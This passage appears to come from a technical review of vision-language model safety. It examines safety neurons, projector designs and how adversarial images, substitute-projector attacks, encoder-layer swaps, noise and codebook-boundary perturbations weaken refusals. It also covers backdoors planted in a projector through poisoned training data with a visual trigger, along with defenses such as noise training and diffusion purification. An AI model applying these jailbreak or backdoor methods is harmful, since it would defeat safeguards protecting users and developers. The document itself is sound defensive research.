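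The same search with harmful images and a neutral question found at most nine neurons in any model, and none in two of them. The zero for GLM-4.1V is weak evidence because the model refused only 5.7% of these inputs before any neurons were disabled. The few visual neurons strongly affected refusals of images from the collection used to find them. Disabling the only one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusals on that collection by 40 points but had no effect on the separate evaluation set. The visual neurons probably respond to features of that collection, in which 82.5% of the harmful images came from one source.

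With the neutral question, disabling the neurons found with text also lowered refusals of harmful images, by about 20 points on average. Part of the reaction to harmful images therefore seems to depend on the same neurons as the reaction to harmful text. Disabling the visual neurons made some models refuse less and others more.

The search may have missed other routes to a refusal. It measured the probability that an answer's first word would begin one of 17 stock refusal phrases, so it was bound to favour neurons that control how an answer opens. If refusal depends mainly on the first few words, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argue, these are the right neurons to look for. But in some models they mainly control the wording. When the researchers disabled them in Qwen3.5-9B, the stock phrases largely disappeared, but GPT-4o still judged most of the replies to be refusals.

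### Five directions or fifty?

A model could also store a safety signal as a pattern across many neurons. To look for such patterns, Li and colleagues found the directions in the internal state that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, and removed more and more of them. They conclude that about 5 directions capture safety for text, while safety for images needs at least 50. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the refusal rate, counted by stock phrases, fell by these numbers of percentage points:

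| Directions removed | Text, chosen directions | Text, random directions | Images, chosen directions | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

For text, the effect of removing directions leveled off after five, at only five points, so these directions can hardly account for most of the model's ability to refuse. For images, removing a single direction already caused a loss of 30 points. The effect kept growing up to 50 directions, but so did the effect of removing random ones. After subtracting the random effect, the loss barely grew, from 25 points with one direction to 28 with 50.

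Results from the other models support the claim somewhat more. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the image effect grew from 7 points with five directions removed to 42 with fifty removed. In GLM-4.1V, removing five text directions cut 48 points and removing fifty cut 52. However, Li and colleagues report the comparison with random directions only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so some of the growth in the Qwen3-VL models may come from the general damage caused by removing so many directions.

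The evidence that text refusals depend on a small set of neurons is therefore stronger than the evidence that visual safety needs ten times as many directions. These interventions also all took place inside the language backbone, so they could not show how much of the signal the encoder or projector had already lost. However, the shortage of visual safety neurons also appeared in the natively multimodal models.

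## How much of the problem lies in the projector design itself?

The projector is often the only new component of a VLM, but the evidence suggests that it only partly explains why the whole model can behave worse than its components did. Some projectors give attackers another weakness to exploit, and how developers train the projector can affect refusals. But LLaVA's simple projector seems to add little to the damage from attacks on the encoder, and attackers can also mislead and jailbreak models that have no such projector.

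### Compressed and uncompressed projectors

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared LLaVA's two-layer network with the Q-Former in InstructBLIP. They call a projector compressed if it always produces a small, fixed number of visual tokens (32 for the Q-Former), and uncompressed if the number depends on how many patches there are. By this definition, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 have uncompressed projectors, even though they merge neighbouring patches.

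The main test used 2,000 questions from VQAv2. For each image, Zhang and colleagues computed one change that distorts the encoder's output as much as possible, and another that does the same to the projector's output. If the second change damages the answers more, the projector has added a weakness. With a budget of 8/255, the scores were:

| Model | Projector | Clean image | Attack on encoder output | Attack on projector output |
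|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Two-layer network | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Two-layer network | 78.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | Q-Former | 75.5 | 44.9 | 41.5 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | Q-Former | 68.2 | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | Q-Former | 72.4 | 43.5 | 34.2 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | Q-Former | 71.9 | 43.6 | 31.0 |

Targeting the Q-Former lowered InstructBLIP's performance by a further 3 to 13 points, but targeting LLaVA's projector was about two points less effective than targeting its encoder.

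These attacks require the weights of the encoder and the projector, but not of the language model. Zhang and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who has the public encoder and knows only the target's projector type. This attacker trains a substitute projector with a different language model and uses it to compute the image change. Against InstructBLIP, one substitute lowered the average score by 3.1 points more than the encoder attack did, and three substitutes together lowered it by 5.3 points more. Against LLaVA-1.6, substitutes always did less damage than the encoder attack.

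The comparison within each model is sound, but the one between the two families is much less so. When the attack ignored the projector, InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B lost about 31 points and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 8. That difference of about 23 points is roughly four fifths of the gap between them under the projector attack. The two models differ in training and in encoder, with CLIP ViT-L/14 in LLaVA and the larger EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 in InstructBLIP. The Q-Former may also pass on more of the same distortion, but this experiment can't separate these causes.

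The four InstructBLIP models have nearly identical encoders and the same projector architecture, yet the additional loss was 3.5 points with Vicuna-7B and 12.6 with FlanT5-XXL. A second attack method, which penalises large changes instead of setting a fixed budget, widened this difference. The FlanT5-XXL model scored 41.5 when that method targeted the encoder and 11.5 when it targeted the Q-Former, while the Vicuna-7B model scored 43.6 and 40.2. So the weakness depends on the language model, or on how the Q-Former's weights adapted to it, as well as on the architecture. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports that VLMs are vulnerable to image attacks whichever language model they use, but the InstructBLIP results suggest that the choice of language model can affect how badly they fail.

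#### How compression could make an attack easier

LLaVA's projector converts each patch's encoder vector into a visual token separately. An attacker can change a token only by changing the encoder's vector for that patch, so attacking the projector's output is mostly the same as attacking the encoder's output with some directions weighted more heavily.

A Q-Former's queries also decide which patches to use. In simplified form, the output for query k is

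hₖ = Σᵢ aₖᵢ · V zᵢ, with aₖᵢ = exp(sₖᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sₖⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the vector for patch i, V is a weight matrix, and the score sₖᵢ measures how well the patch matches the query. An attacker can change both the patch vectors and the weights aₖᵢ that determine how much each patch contributes.

Suppose a query gives a dog patch a score of 2 and a grass patch a score of 1, so that softmax puts 73% of the weight on the dog. If an attacker lowers the dog's score by one and raises the grass's by one, the grass gets 73% instead. Because the projector outputs only 32 tokens, the backbone may have no other token that still describes the dog. An attack on the encoder alone uses part of its perturbation budget to distort patches that would have received little weight from the queries anyway.

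Zhang and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but they checked whether the small number of tokens was to blame. They averaged LLaVA's 576 tokens down to 144 and then to 36. Even with 36 tokens, attacking the projector's output was less effective than attacking the encoder's (67.3 compared with 66.7). They call this conclusive evidence that the architecture matters and the number of tokens doesn't. It is good evidence that having few tokens isn't enough to create the weakness. But they did not test a Q-Former with 576 queries, so having few tokens may still matter when the projector also chooses between patches.

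Other results for Q-Former models look more favourable. BLIP-2's answers never changed in the *VisInject* tests, and noise and blur caused no more loss after the encoder in the BLIP models than in LLaVA. These results are compatible with the findings on InstructBLIP, because a query that combines many patches may average out random damage but still be easy to redirect with a calculated change, just as an image classifier can tolerate noise but fail under an attack.

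Zhang and colleagues recommend uncompressed projectors where security matters. This is reasonable if everything else is equal, but it doesn't mean that a model like LLaVA is robust. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a different attack with half the budget lowered the VQAv2 score of a LLaVA-1.5-7B system from 75.5 to 28.4. The loss of only 8 points in the projector study therefore depends as much on the attack as on the model.

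### Hiding a behaviour in the projector

An attacker can also plant a fault in the projector. *ProjLens* (2026) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The researchers trained only the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B and left the encoder and language model frozen. The training data contained about one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and each poisoned example paired an image containing the trigger with the answer the attacker wanted.

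| Planted behaviour | Success when the trigger is present | POPE score afterwards (80.2% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless question | 91.8% | 80.9% |
| Adding the attacker's sentence to a caption | 98.3% | 79.2% |
| Describing a different picture | 97.0% | 82.2% |
| Answering a harmful request | 82.0% | 62.5% |

POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there. In the first three cases the score barely changed, so an ordinary quality check would probably have missed the backdoor. The fourth case lost almost 18 points on POPE and fell from 24.3% to 17.7% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, so the conclusion in *ProjLens* that general ability survives isn't true of that case.

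The fourth case also differs from a usual jailbreak. Without the trigger, the model gave harmless replies to only 25% of the test's requests before training and to 99% afterwards. So the training mostly taught a permissive model to refuse, except when an image contained the trigger.

#### A small change inside a large one

To find where the backdoor was stored, the researchers subtracted the original projector weights from the new ones. Any such difference ΔW can be written as a sum of simple parts:

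ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies in one direction, v, and adds a corresponding amount of one output direction, u. The number σ is the part's strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank of a matrix is the number of parts with a strength above zero, so a low-rank change has only a few such parts. For the projector's second layer, three parts take about 25,000 numbers to specify, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix.

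The total change was not low-rank. For three of the four backdoors, the strongest part accounted for only about 20% of it. Yet removing a few parts could disable a backdoor. With the planted refusal, the model answered 6.0% of questions about triggered images correctly. Removing the two strongest parts from either layer's change raised accuracy to 70.5%, slightly above the 66.7% for clean images. Adding three parts per layer to a clean projector reproduced the hidden refusal in 75.4% of cases, and another low-rank version reached 89.1%.

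For the planted jailbreak, removing a single part from the first layer's change raised the share of harmless replies from 28.9% to 86.9%. The model kept the refusals it had learned from the same training, so the exception seemed to be stored separately.

The pattern is much weaker for the two captioning backdoors. On triggered images, the score for the different-picture backdoor rose from 0.18 to at most 0.42, compared with 0.95 on clean images. For the added-sentence backdoor, it rose from 0.37 to at most 0.42, compared with 0.92 on clean images. Support for the general claim that backdoors occupy a low-rank part of the projector therefore comes mainly from the other two of the four cases.

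*ProjLens* suggests that the poisoned projector pushes every visual token in one shared direction, towards the attacker's chosen output. Tokens with larger feature vectors move further, and the trigger changes the size of some vectors. Tokens from clean images move too, which would explain why the probability of the planted refusal on clean images rose from 13.3% to 50.9% even though the model still answered them normally. The correlation between vector size and movement is above 0.95, but this doesn't prove that the change in size activates the backdoor.

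Two other triggers, both small and confined to part of the image, worked in only 1.5% and 7.7% of cases. A classifier also had trouble distinguishing triggered from clean images by the projector's output. One likely reason is that these triggers barely changed the frozen encoder's output, so the projector would have received nearly the same input with or without them.

These experiments show that a backdoor can be hidden in the projector alone. They don't show that the projector is more vulnerable than the encoder or the backbone, because the researchers didn't poison those for comparison. The attacker must also be able to influence the training data, which is a much stronger assumption than being able to upload an image. Still, developers who reuse public components could have a backdoored VLM even after confirming that the encoder and language model exactly match the published files, because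 the only altered file would be the projector, which might hold just 0.3% of the parameters.

### Feeding the projector from the wrong encoder layer

LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 24 layers, and its projector was trained on the output of the second-to-last layer. Every layer's output has the same shape, so the projector can process an earlier layer's output without a technical error. A developer might do this to save computation.

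Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, tested what happens to refusals. They combined harmful text requests with harmless images and changed only the encoder layer. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the answers. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over groups of layers, on three sets of requests, and accuracy on ordinary VQAv2 questions:

| Encoder layers | Custom set | Red-team requests | AdvBench requests | VQAv2 accuracy |
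|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 53.8% | 83.3% | 24.8% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 49.3% | 53.5% | 47.3% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% | 48.6% | 51.2% | 74.1% |

Bachu and colleagues attribute the increase to unfamiliar input. The projector never saw features from the encoder's earlier layers in training, so the visual tokens it produces from them fall in regions of the embedding space where the backbone hasn't learned to refuse. This fits the earlier finding that a blank image can weaken LLaVA's refusals. In both cases, the wording of the request is unchanged and the image is harmless.

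The size of the effect is uncertain. On the red-team requests, the three groups are within about five points of each other. The custom set pairs each of ten requests with each of ten images, so its 100 tests are far from independent. A separate model trained on human preferences also ranked the groups in the opposite order, with answers from layers 1 to 8 scoring highest. Bachu and colleagues attribute this partly to replies that agree to help but contain no instructions, which Llama Guard still classifies as unsafe. With features from the earliest layers, the model gets little usable information from the image, and some of the answers counted as successful attacks may be useless to an attacker.

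They then trained the backbone to refuse while it received features from these layers, keeping the encoder and projector frozen. Averaged over all layers, attack success fell from 64.6% to 38.0% on the custom set and from 50.6% to 10.5% on the red-team requests. VQAv2 accuracy hardly changed. The backbone can therefore learn to refuse even when the projector produces strange tokens, so the fault seems to lie in the mismatch between the projector and the backbone rather than in the projector alone.

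This result is a warning for developers who modify a finished model rather than an attack in the usual sense, because an ordinary user can't choose the encoder layer. Qwen3-VL also uses several encoder layers, but its developers trained it that way, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

### Moving visual tokens closer to words

If unfamiliar tokens weaken refusals, a developer could train the projector to produce more familiar ones. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*. Of the studies of refusals here, theirs comes closest to an experiment on the projector, because it changes only the objective of the first training stage, when the encoder and language model are frozen.

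They first measured the modality gap, using the average and spread of image and text representations in each backbone layer, and found a correlation of 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers in finished models. When they measured the gap after the first stage, its correlation with the later unsafe rate was 0.78. They call both correlations strong, but they report only five models and name only four. Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a value above about 0.88 with five models.

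The intervention is more informative. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty to the captioning objective:

L = L_caption + α · (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

The vₐ are the m visual tokens of an image, the t_b are the n token embeddings of its caption, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues say that this enforces a fine-grained match between image and text. The formula doesn't support that. For any one visual token v,

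(1/n) Σ_b ‖v − t_b‖² = ‖v − t̄‖² + constant

where t̄ is the average of the caption's embeddings. The penalty therefore pulls every patch towards the same average point, whether it shows a dog or the sky. Only the captioning objective keeps the patches distinct. ReGap makes visual tokens more like text in general, which is useful for testing the unfamiliar-input explanation, but it doesn't teach the projector which patch belongs with which word.

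The unsafe rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Test | Original Vicuna-7B, text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, photographs from the web | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| HADES, generated images | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| HADES requests, adversarial images | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture with lettering | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep, harmful request shown as lettering | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |

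On HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests with images, ReGap removed about 39% of the difference between LLaVA and the original language model when the images were web photographs, and 12% when they were generated. It had no effect on FigStep, where the harmful request is in the picture. Averaged over all seven tests, the unsafe rate fell from 50.4% to 44.8%, and the average score on ten tests of general ability fell from 49.6 to 48.5.

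Other models improved more. The average unsafe rate fell from 39.5% to 30.6% for ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% for MiniGPT-4. However, both were trained on less data than the published versions, and MiniGPT-4 could only be tested on HADES.

Applying the penalty in deeper layers of the backbone lowered the unsafe rate for web photographs only to about 63% and slightly raised the rate for generated images. This supports the idea that the projector's output is the right place to intervene.

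ReGap shows that projector training can affect refusals, but most of the loss remains in LLaVA. One reason may be that the comparison uses the original Vicuna as its baseline. No projector can restore refusals that the language model lost in LLaVA's second training stage. Testing the finished LLaVA on text alone would show how much of the remaining difference this explains.

SimCLIP, an encoder trained to resist adversarial changes, lowered the average unsafe rate by 6.2 points on its own, and ReGap alone lowered it by 5.6. Together they lowered it by 16.9 points, more than the 12 or so expected if their effects were independent. The contributions of the encoder and the projector may therefore not be separable into fixed shares.

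### Models that take in images another way

In Llama 3.2 Vision, the cross-attention layers add image information to the internal state h at each text position:

h′ = h + Attention(h, image features)

Without an image, the added term disappears, so visual training should leave the frozen language model's text-only refusals unchanged. The model is still vulnerable when there is an image. Bachu and colleagues found that using features from intermediate encoder layers also made Llama 3.2 Vision more likely to give harmful answers. Very small changes to an image made OpenFlamingo, which also uses cross-attention, produce text chosen by an attacker.

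Chameleon, a Meta model, represents images as discrete tokens from a fixed list and learned from text and images together from the start, a design known as early fusion. The step that makes the tokens discrete replaces each image vector z with the nearest entry c in a codebook:

token = the k that minimises ‖z − cₖ‖

This rounding removes some small adversarial changes but not others. If two entries lie at 0 and 1, a change from 0.30 to 0.40 has no effect because both values round to 0, but a change from 0.45 to 0.55 switches the token. An attacker can look for vectors near a boundary and push them across.

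Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found that specially computed images could still overcome Chameleon's refusals. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) targeted the tokenizer itself, the network that converts an image into discrete tokens. Attacking its internal features changed the tokens, which damaged classification, image retrieval and captioning. Because the attacks did not depend on the task, a shared tokenizer can be a common weak point, much like a shared CLIP encoder. Training the tokenizer to resist such changes, with everything else frozen, improved robustness, which again suggests that much of the problem lies in the visual component.

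Two benchmarks cover unified models, which both interpret and generate images. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models, VLMs and unified models with 2,939 harmful requests. The open unified models were less safe than specialised ones, especially when generating images, and did not reliably refuse requests that their underlying language models refused. *UniSAFE* (2026) tested 15 unified models and also found them more vulnerable when generating images than text. In some cases a model identified a request as harmful but still produced the image.

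These results are evidence against the idea that closer integration will solve the problem, but they reveal little about projectors. Models are called "unified" because of what they can do, whatever their architecture. The unified models in Peng and colleagues' study include Chameleon and Emu3, which use discrete tokens for images, and Janus, whose newer version keeps separate visual encoding paths for interpreting and generating images. Producing a harmful image is also a different failure from answering a harmful question, and a projection-based VLM that outputs only text can't produce images.

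There is less direct evidence on encoder-free models such as Gemma 4 12B. Removing the encoder stops an attacker from preparing an image on a public copy of it, but anyone with the model's weights can still calculate how each pixel affects the output. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* argues that these models develop something like an encoder of their own. They may also develop an encoder's weaknesses.

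Natively multimodal training doesn't guarantee better visual refusals either, since Li, Zhang and colleagues found few visual safety neurons in both adapted and native models.

### What would isolate the projector

Comparisons between finished models can show that a problem isn't unique to one design. For example, one successful attack on an early-fusion model disproves the claim that only projectors allow such attacks. But such comparisons can't show how much of the problem a design causes, because the models also differ in size, data, encoder and safety training. Even models with the same design can behave very differently. With a harmful image attached, Qwen3-VL-8B refused far more harmful text requests than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although both are projection-based. If a natively multimodal model did as well as Qwen3-VL-8B, that alone wouldn't show that its architecture was the reason.

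A controlled experiment would keep everything except the projector fixed. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* offers a pattern, since it keeps the LLaVA-1.5-7B framework and exchanges the vision encoder. With one encoder, the average caption score fell from 100.3 to 9.6 under attack at 4/255. With another, it fell from 87.6 to 55.0. The same approach could work with a fixed encoder and four projectors:

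- LLaVA's two-layer network with 576 tokens
- the same network, averaged down to 36 tokens
- a Q-Former with 36 queries
- a Q-Former with 576 queries

Testing a Q-Former with 576 queries would separate the effect of projector type from the effect of token count. If the Q-Former remained more vulnerable, the cause would more likely be how it selects information than how much it compresses it.

All four models should start from the same language model and be trained on the same data in the same order. Because they share a frozen encoder, an image attacked through the encoder would give each projector the same distorted features, so any difference in the answers would have to come from the projector or the language model. The researchers should also run attacks designed for each projector and for each complete model, since a weak attack can make a model look robust.

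To measure refusals, the experiment would test each model with text alone, a blank image and an ordinary photograph, and include harmless requests that sound dangerous. One version should keep the language model frozen, so that any difference must come from the visual tokens. A second should train the language model as usual, to show whether some projectors lead to more damaging changes in its weights.

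This would take little compute by the standards of the field. Training a model three times with each of four projectors would take roughly two weeks on one machine with eight A100 GPUs at LLaVA-1.5's training speed, if the Q-Formers trained equally fast.

This comparison is difficult because a Q-Former normally needs much more data. InstructBLIP's first stage used over 200 times as many image-text pairs as LLaVA-1.5's. With equal data, the Q-Former models might interpret images too poorly for a fair comparison, since a model that can't read a harmful image may appear safe. Giving them enough data to reach equal accuracy would mean the training was no longer the same. The experiment should therefore include both versions, and a difference that appeared in both would be good evidence that the projector is responsible. The equivalent test for natively multimodal models would be far more expensive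 because it would require training at least one large model from scratch on matched data.

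## Do the weaknesses make each other worse?

A model has a compound vulnerability if its safety alignment fails more often once its perception has failed. With V for a perception failure and A for an alignment failure, the condition is

P(A | V) > P(A | not V)

The left side is the rate of alignment failure when the model misreads the image, and the right side is the rate when it reads the image correctly. If the two rates are equal, the model has two separate faults that sometimes occur together.

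Suppose perception fails in 10% of cases and alignment in 5%. If the failures are independent, both occur in 0.5% of cases. Now suppose instead that alignment fails in 20% of the cases where perception has failed, and still in 5% of the others. For 1,000 requests, the two situations compare as follows:

| Out of 1,000 requests | Independent | Compound |
|---|---|---|
| Perception failures | 100 | 100 |
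| Alignment failures when perception works | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Alignment failures when perception fails | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Both fail | 5 (0.5%) | 20 (2%) |
| All alignment failures | 50 (5%) | 65 (6.5%) |
| At least one failure | 145 (14.5%) | 145 (14.5%) |

Joint failures are four times as common in the compound case, but the number of requests with at least one failure is the same. The formula for that number shows why:

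P(at least one) = P(V) + P(not V) · P(A | not V) = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

An evaluation that reports only the share of requests with any fault would miss the rise in alignment failures after perception failures, because all 15 additional alignment failures fall on requests that already counted as perception failures. A separate safety benchmark would give an alignment failure rate of 6.5%, but that figure wouldn't show that perception was part of the cause. Small tests would probably miss the effect too, since the expected number of joint failures in 100 requests is two in the compound case and 0.5 in the independent case.

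A higher rate of alignment failure among misread images also doesn't show that the misreading caused it. Dark, cluttered pictures might be both harder to read and more likely to accompany harmful requests. The better test is to damage the images in a set of requests, keep everything else the same, and record for each request whether the model could still read the image and whether it refused. Recording both matters because damage can affect refusals without any misreading, as the blank images did in LLaVA. If the harmful part of a request is in the picture, misreading may instead prevent the model from complying.

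### Random noise and toxic answers

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, measured both general ability and safety under Gaussian noise, though on different sets of questions. The noise shifted each colour value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

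The evaluation measured general ability with MM-Vet and safety with 1,200 text prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations. The Perspective API, an automatic rater, scored each answer for profanity, threats and four other kinds of abusive language. An answer counted as a successful attack if any score was above 0.5.

| Model | MM-Vet, clean | MM-Vet, noisy | Toxic answers, clean | Toxic answers, noisy |
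|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8% | 44.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5% | 57.2% |

All three models became less capable and more toxic. LLaVA's increase in toxicity may be partly chance, since Wang and colleagues give a margin of ±1.6 points for MiniGPT-4's clean result alone. The other two increases are too large to be explained by chance.

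The supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* adds four later models at three noise levels, given here as standard deviations:

| Toxic answers | Clean | 30/255 | 50/255 | 70/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 45.4% | 46.4% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| Ivy-VLM-3B | 29.9% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.9% | 51.5% | 52.8% | 54.0% |

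The rate rises at every step for every model, which is hard to attribute to chance even though some of the steps are small. Llama 3.2 Vision, which takes in images through cross-attention, changed least, but a single cross-attention model isn't enough evidence that the design is the reason.

These results are good evidence that image noise can make a VLM's answers more toxic, but weaker evidence about refusals. Producing a toxic continuation is a different failure from complying with a dangerous request, and most of the increase came from milder categories. In InternVL2, noise raised the profanity rate from 40.2% to 45.9% but the severe toxicity rate only from 1.9% to 2.0%. In LLaVA, severe toxicity fell from 3.7% to 2.9%.

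They also don't show that misreading the image caused the toxicity. The picture in the safety test was unrelated to the text prompt, so the model could hardly misread anything that mattered to its answer. Models that lost a larger share of their MM-Vet score did have a larger increase in toxic answers. MiniGPT-4 lost the most (10%), followed by InternVL2 (9%) and LLaVA (5%). But two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and a model that is generally sensitive to noise would show both effects even if neither caused the other.

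#### Why noise might have this effect

Wang and colleagues conjecture that noise moves the input into regions that training covered poorly, where the model's safety training has less influence. The conjecture resembles the explanation for why a blank image weakens LLaVA's refusals, and it doesn't require the model to misread anything.

The mathematics they offer for it doesn't work. They define a loss that measures how far the answer is from a chosen harmful text, then propose that noise increases this loss. That would make the answers less like the harmful text. They also describe the effect of noise with a linear approximation, but random noise pushes equally in opposite directions, so its linear effects average out to zero. A consistent increase has to come from the next term. If r(x) is the chance of a toxic answer with image x, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then for small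 σ

average r(x + noise) ≈ r(x) + (σ²/2) · Σᵢ ∂²r/∂xᵢ²

Noise raises the average risk if the risk curves upward around the clean image, as it would near a low point. Safety training on clean images could plausibly produce such a low point, although nobody measured the curvature here.

The formula predicts that doubling the noise will quadruple the increase. For MiniGPT-4, doubling the noise from 15/255 to 30/255 multiplied the increase by only 2.5, from 3.7 points to 9.3. The increase then reached 11.5 points at 50/255 and fell back to 9.3 at 75/255. So the approximation holds at most for weak noise, and the harm random noise can do seems to be limited.

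### Safety training on clean and noisy images

Wang and colleagues tried to fix the problem with further training on noisy images. Their data set, Robust-VLGuard, contains 4,467 general instructions and 2,000 safety examples. Half of the safety examples come from VLGuard, an earlier set whose images and requests belong together. The other half come from a text-only collection, and the researchers attached unrelated photographs to 500 of these. They added noise of varying strength to the training images 70% of the time. Training took about three hours on one A100 GPU.

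For comparison, they also trained each model on a mixture of 3,000 VLGuard examples and 5,000 general ones, following VLGuard's original recipe.

| Model and training | MM-Vet, clean | Toxic answers, clean | Toxic answers, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, original | 59.9 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| InternVL2, VLGuard | 42.9 | 27.7% | 39.9% |
| InternVL2, Robust-VLGuard | 56.2 | 29.9% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 33.0 | 57.7% | 60.1% |
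| LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard | 28.8 | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Robust-VLGuard | 30.3 | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| MiniGPT-4, original | 26.7 | 34.8% | 44.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, VLGuard | 17.5 | 41.3% | 43.7% |
| MiniGPT-4, Robust-VLGuard | 26.9 | 16.0% | 16.5% |

InternVL2 shows the clearest sign of a compound effect in the study. VLGuard training lowered its toxic answers by 22.8 points on clean images but only 17.3 on noisy ones, so noise cancelled about a quarter of the benefit. Robust-VLGuard lowered them by about the same amount on clean and noisy images (20.6 and 22.7 points). The other two models didn't show this pattern. VLGuard helped LLaVA equally with and without noise, and made MiniGPT-4 more toxic on clean images.

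Training on VLGuard also lowered InternVL2's MM-Vet score by 17.0 points, from 59.9 to 42.9. (The paper prints the drop as 7.0.) Training on Robust-VLGuard lowered it by 3.7 points. The two kinds of training differ in both their data and their use of noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much the noise contributed.

For LLaVA and InternVL2, this training changed only the vision encoder, yet the unchanged language model gave toxic answers to text prompts much less often. An encoder can therefore influence alignment even when the picture is irrelevant to the request. Most likely, the new encoder produces features that push the language model towards milder answers whatever the image shows. That would be a useful repair, but it would work like the general push towards refusal in the corrections tested on LLaVA, and wouldn't show that better perception restored the model's judgement.

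### Turning an attack into noise

An image optimised to produce harmful answers is much more effective than random noise. Early demonstrations, which first appeared in 2023, showed that such images could overcome the refusals of safety-aligned models when the attacker had access to the weights. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) cites those by Carlini and colleagues and by Qi, Huang and colleagues, among others.

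Wang and colleagues tested a second repair, DiffPure-VLM, following the method of Qi, Huang and colleagues. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The model adds some noise to the attacked image and then removes it, which also removes part of the attacker's pattern.

With few steps, purification leaves some noise behind, but of a more ordinary kind. Wang and colleagues checked this with the kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution lies in its tails:

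kurtosis = average of ((X − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The attacker's changes had a kurtosis of about 1.6, because many of them lay close to the largest change allowed. After 50 steps of purification, the remaining difference from the clean image had a kurtosis of about 3. A model trained to tolerate Gaussian noise should then be able to cope with what is left. With a budget of 32/255, the rates of toxic answers were:

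| Model | Clean | Random noise | Optimised image | Optimised, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, original | 34.8% | 44.1% | 59.4% | 45.5% |
| MiniGPT-4, Robust-VLGuard | 16.0% | 16.5% | 53.7% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 57.7% | 60.1% | 66.0% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Robust-VLGuard | 43.6% | 42.3% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| InternVL2, original | 50.5% | 57.2% | 65.0% | 53.1% |
| InternVL2, Robust-VLGuard | 29.9% | 34.5% | 70.6% | 33.4% |

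By itself, training on noise did little against the optimised images, and InternVL2 did worse than before. Purification alone returned the original MiniGPT-4 only to about its level on images with random noise. Combining the two brought all three models close to their results on clean images.

The first row also helps to separate the effect of the attacker's exact pattern from the effect of noise. The optimised image raised MiniGPT-4's toxic answers by 24.6 points, and purification removed 13.9 of them, so more than half of the increase depended on the exact pattern the attacker calculated. The remaining 10.7 points are close to the 9.3 that random noise caused, so an optimised attack seems to do some of its damage simply as noise, at least in this model.

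The defence weakened under stronger attacks. At a perturbation size of 64/255, the noise-trained MiniGPT-4 gave toxic answers 30.3% of the time after 50 purification steps and 10.6% after 100. InternVL2's rate never fell below 35.7%. An attacker who knew about the purifier could also account for it when computing the attack, which these tests don't cover. The diffusion model works at only 256 by 256 pixels, so it may remove small text and other detail, but the published results after purification include only toxicity, not MM-Vet scores.

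### When the language model overrides the encoder

Arokiaraj and colleagues found that damage to the encoder's features often does not reach the model's answer, so a perception failure is not a reliable route to other failures. When they tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B report a coconut, they succeeded with only 38 of 200 photographs.

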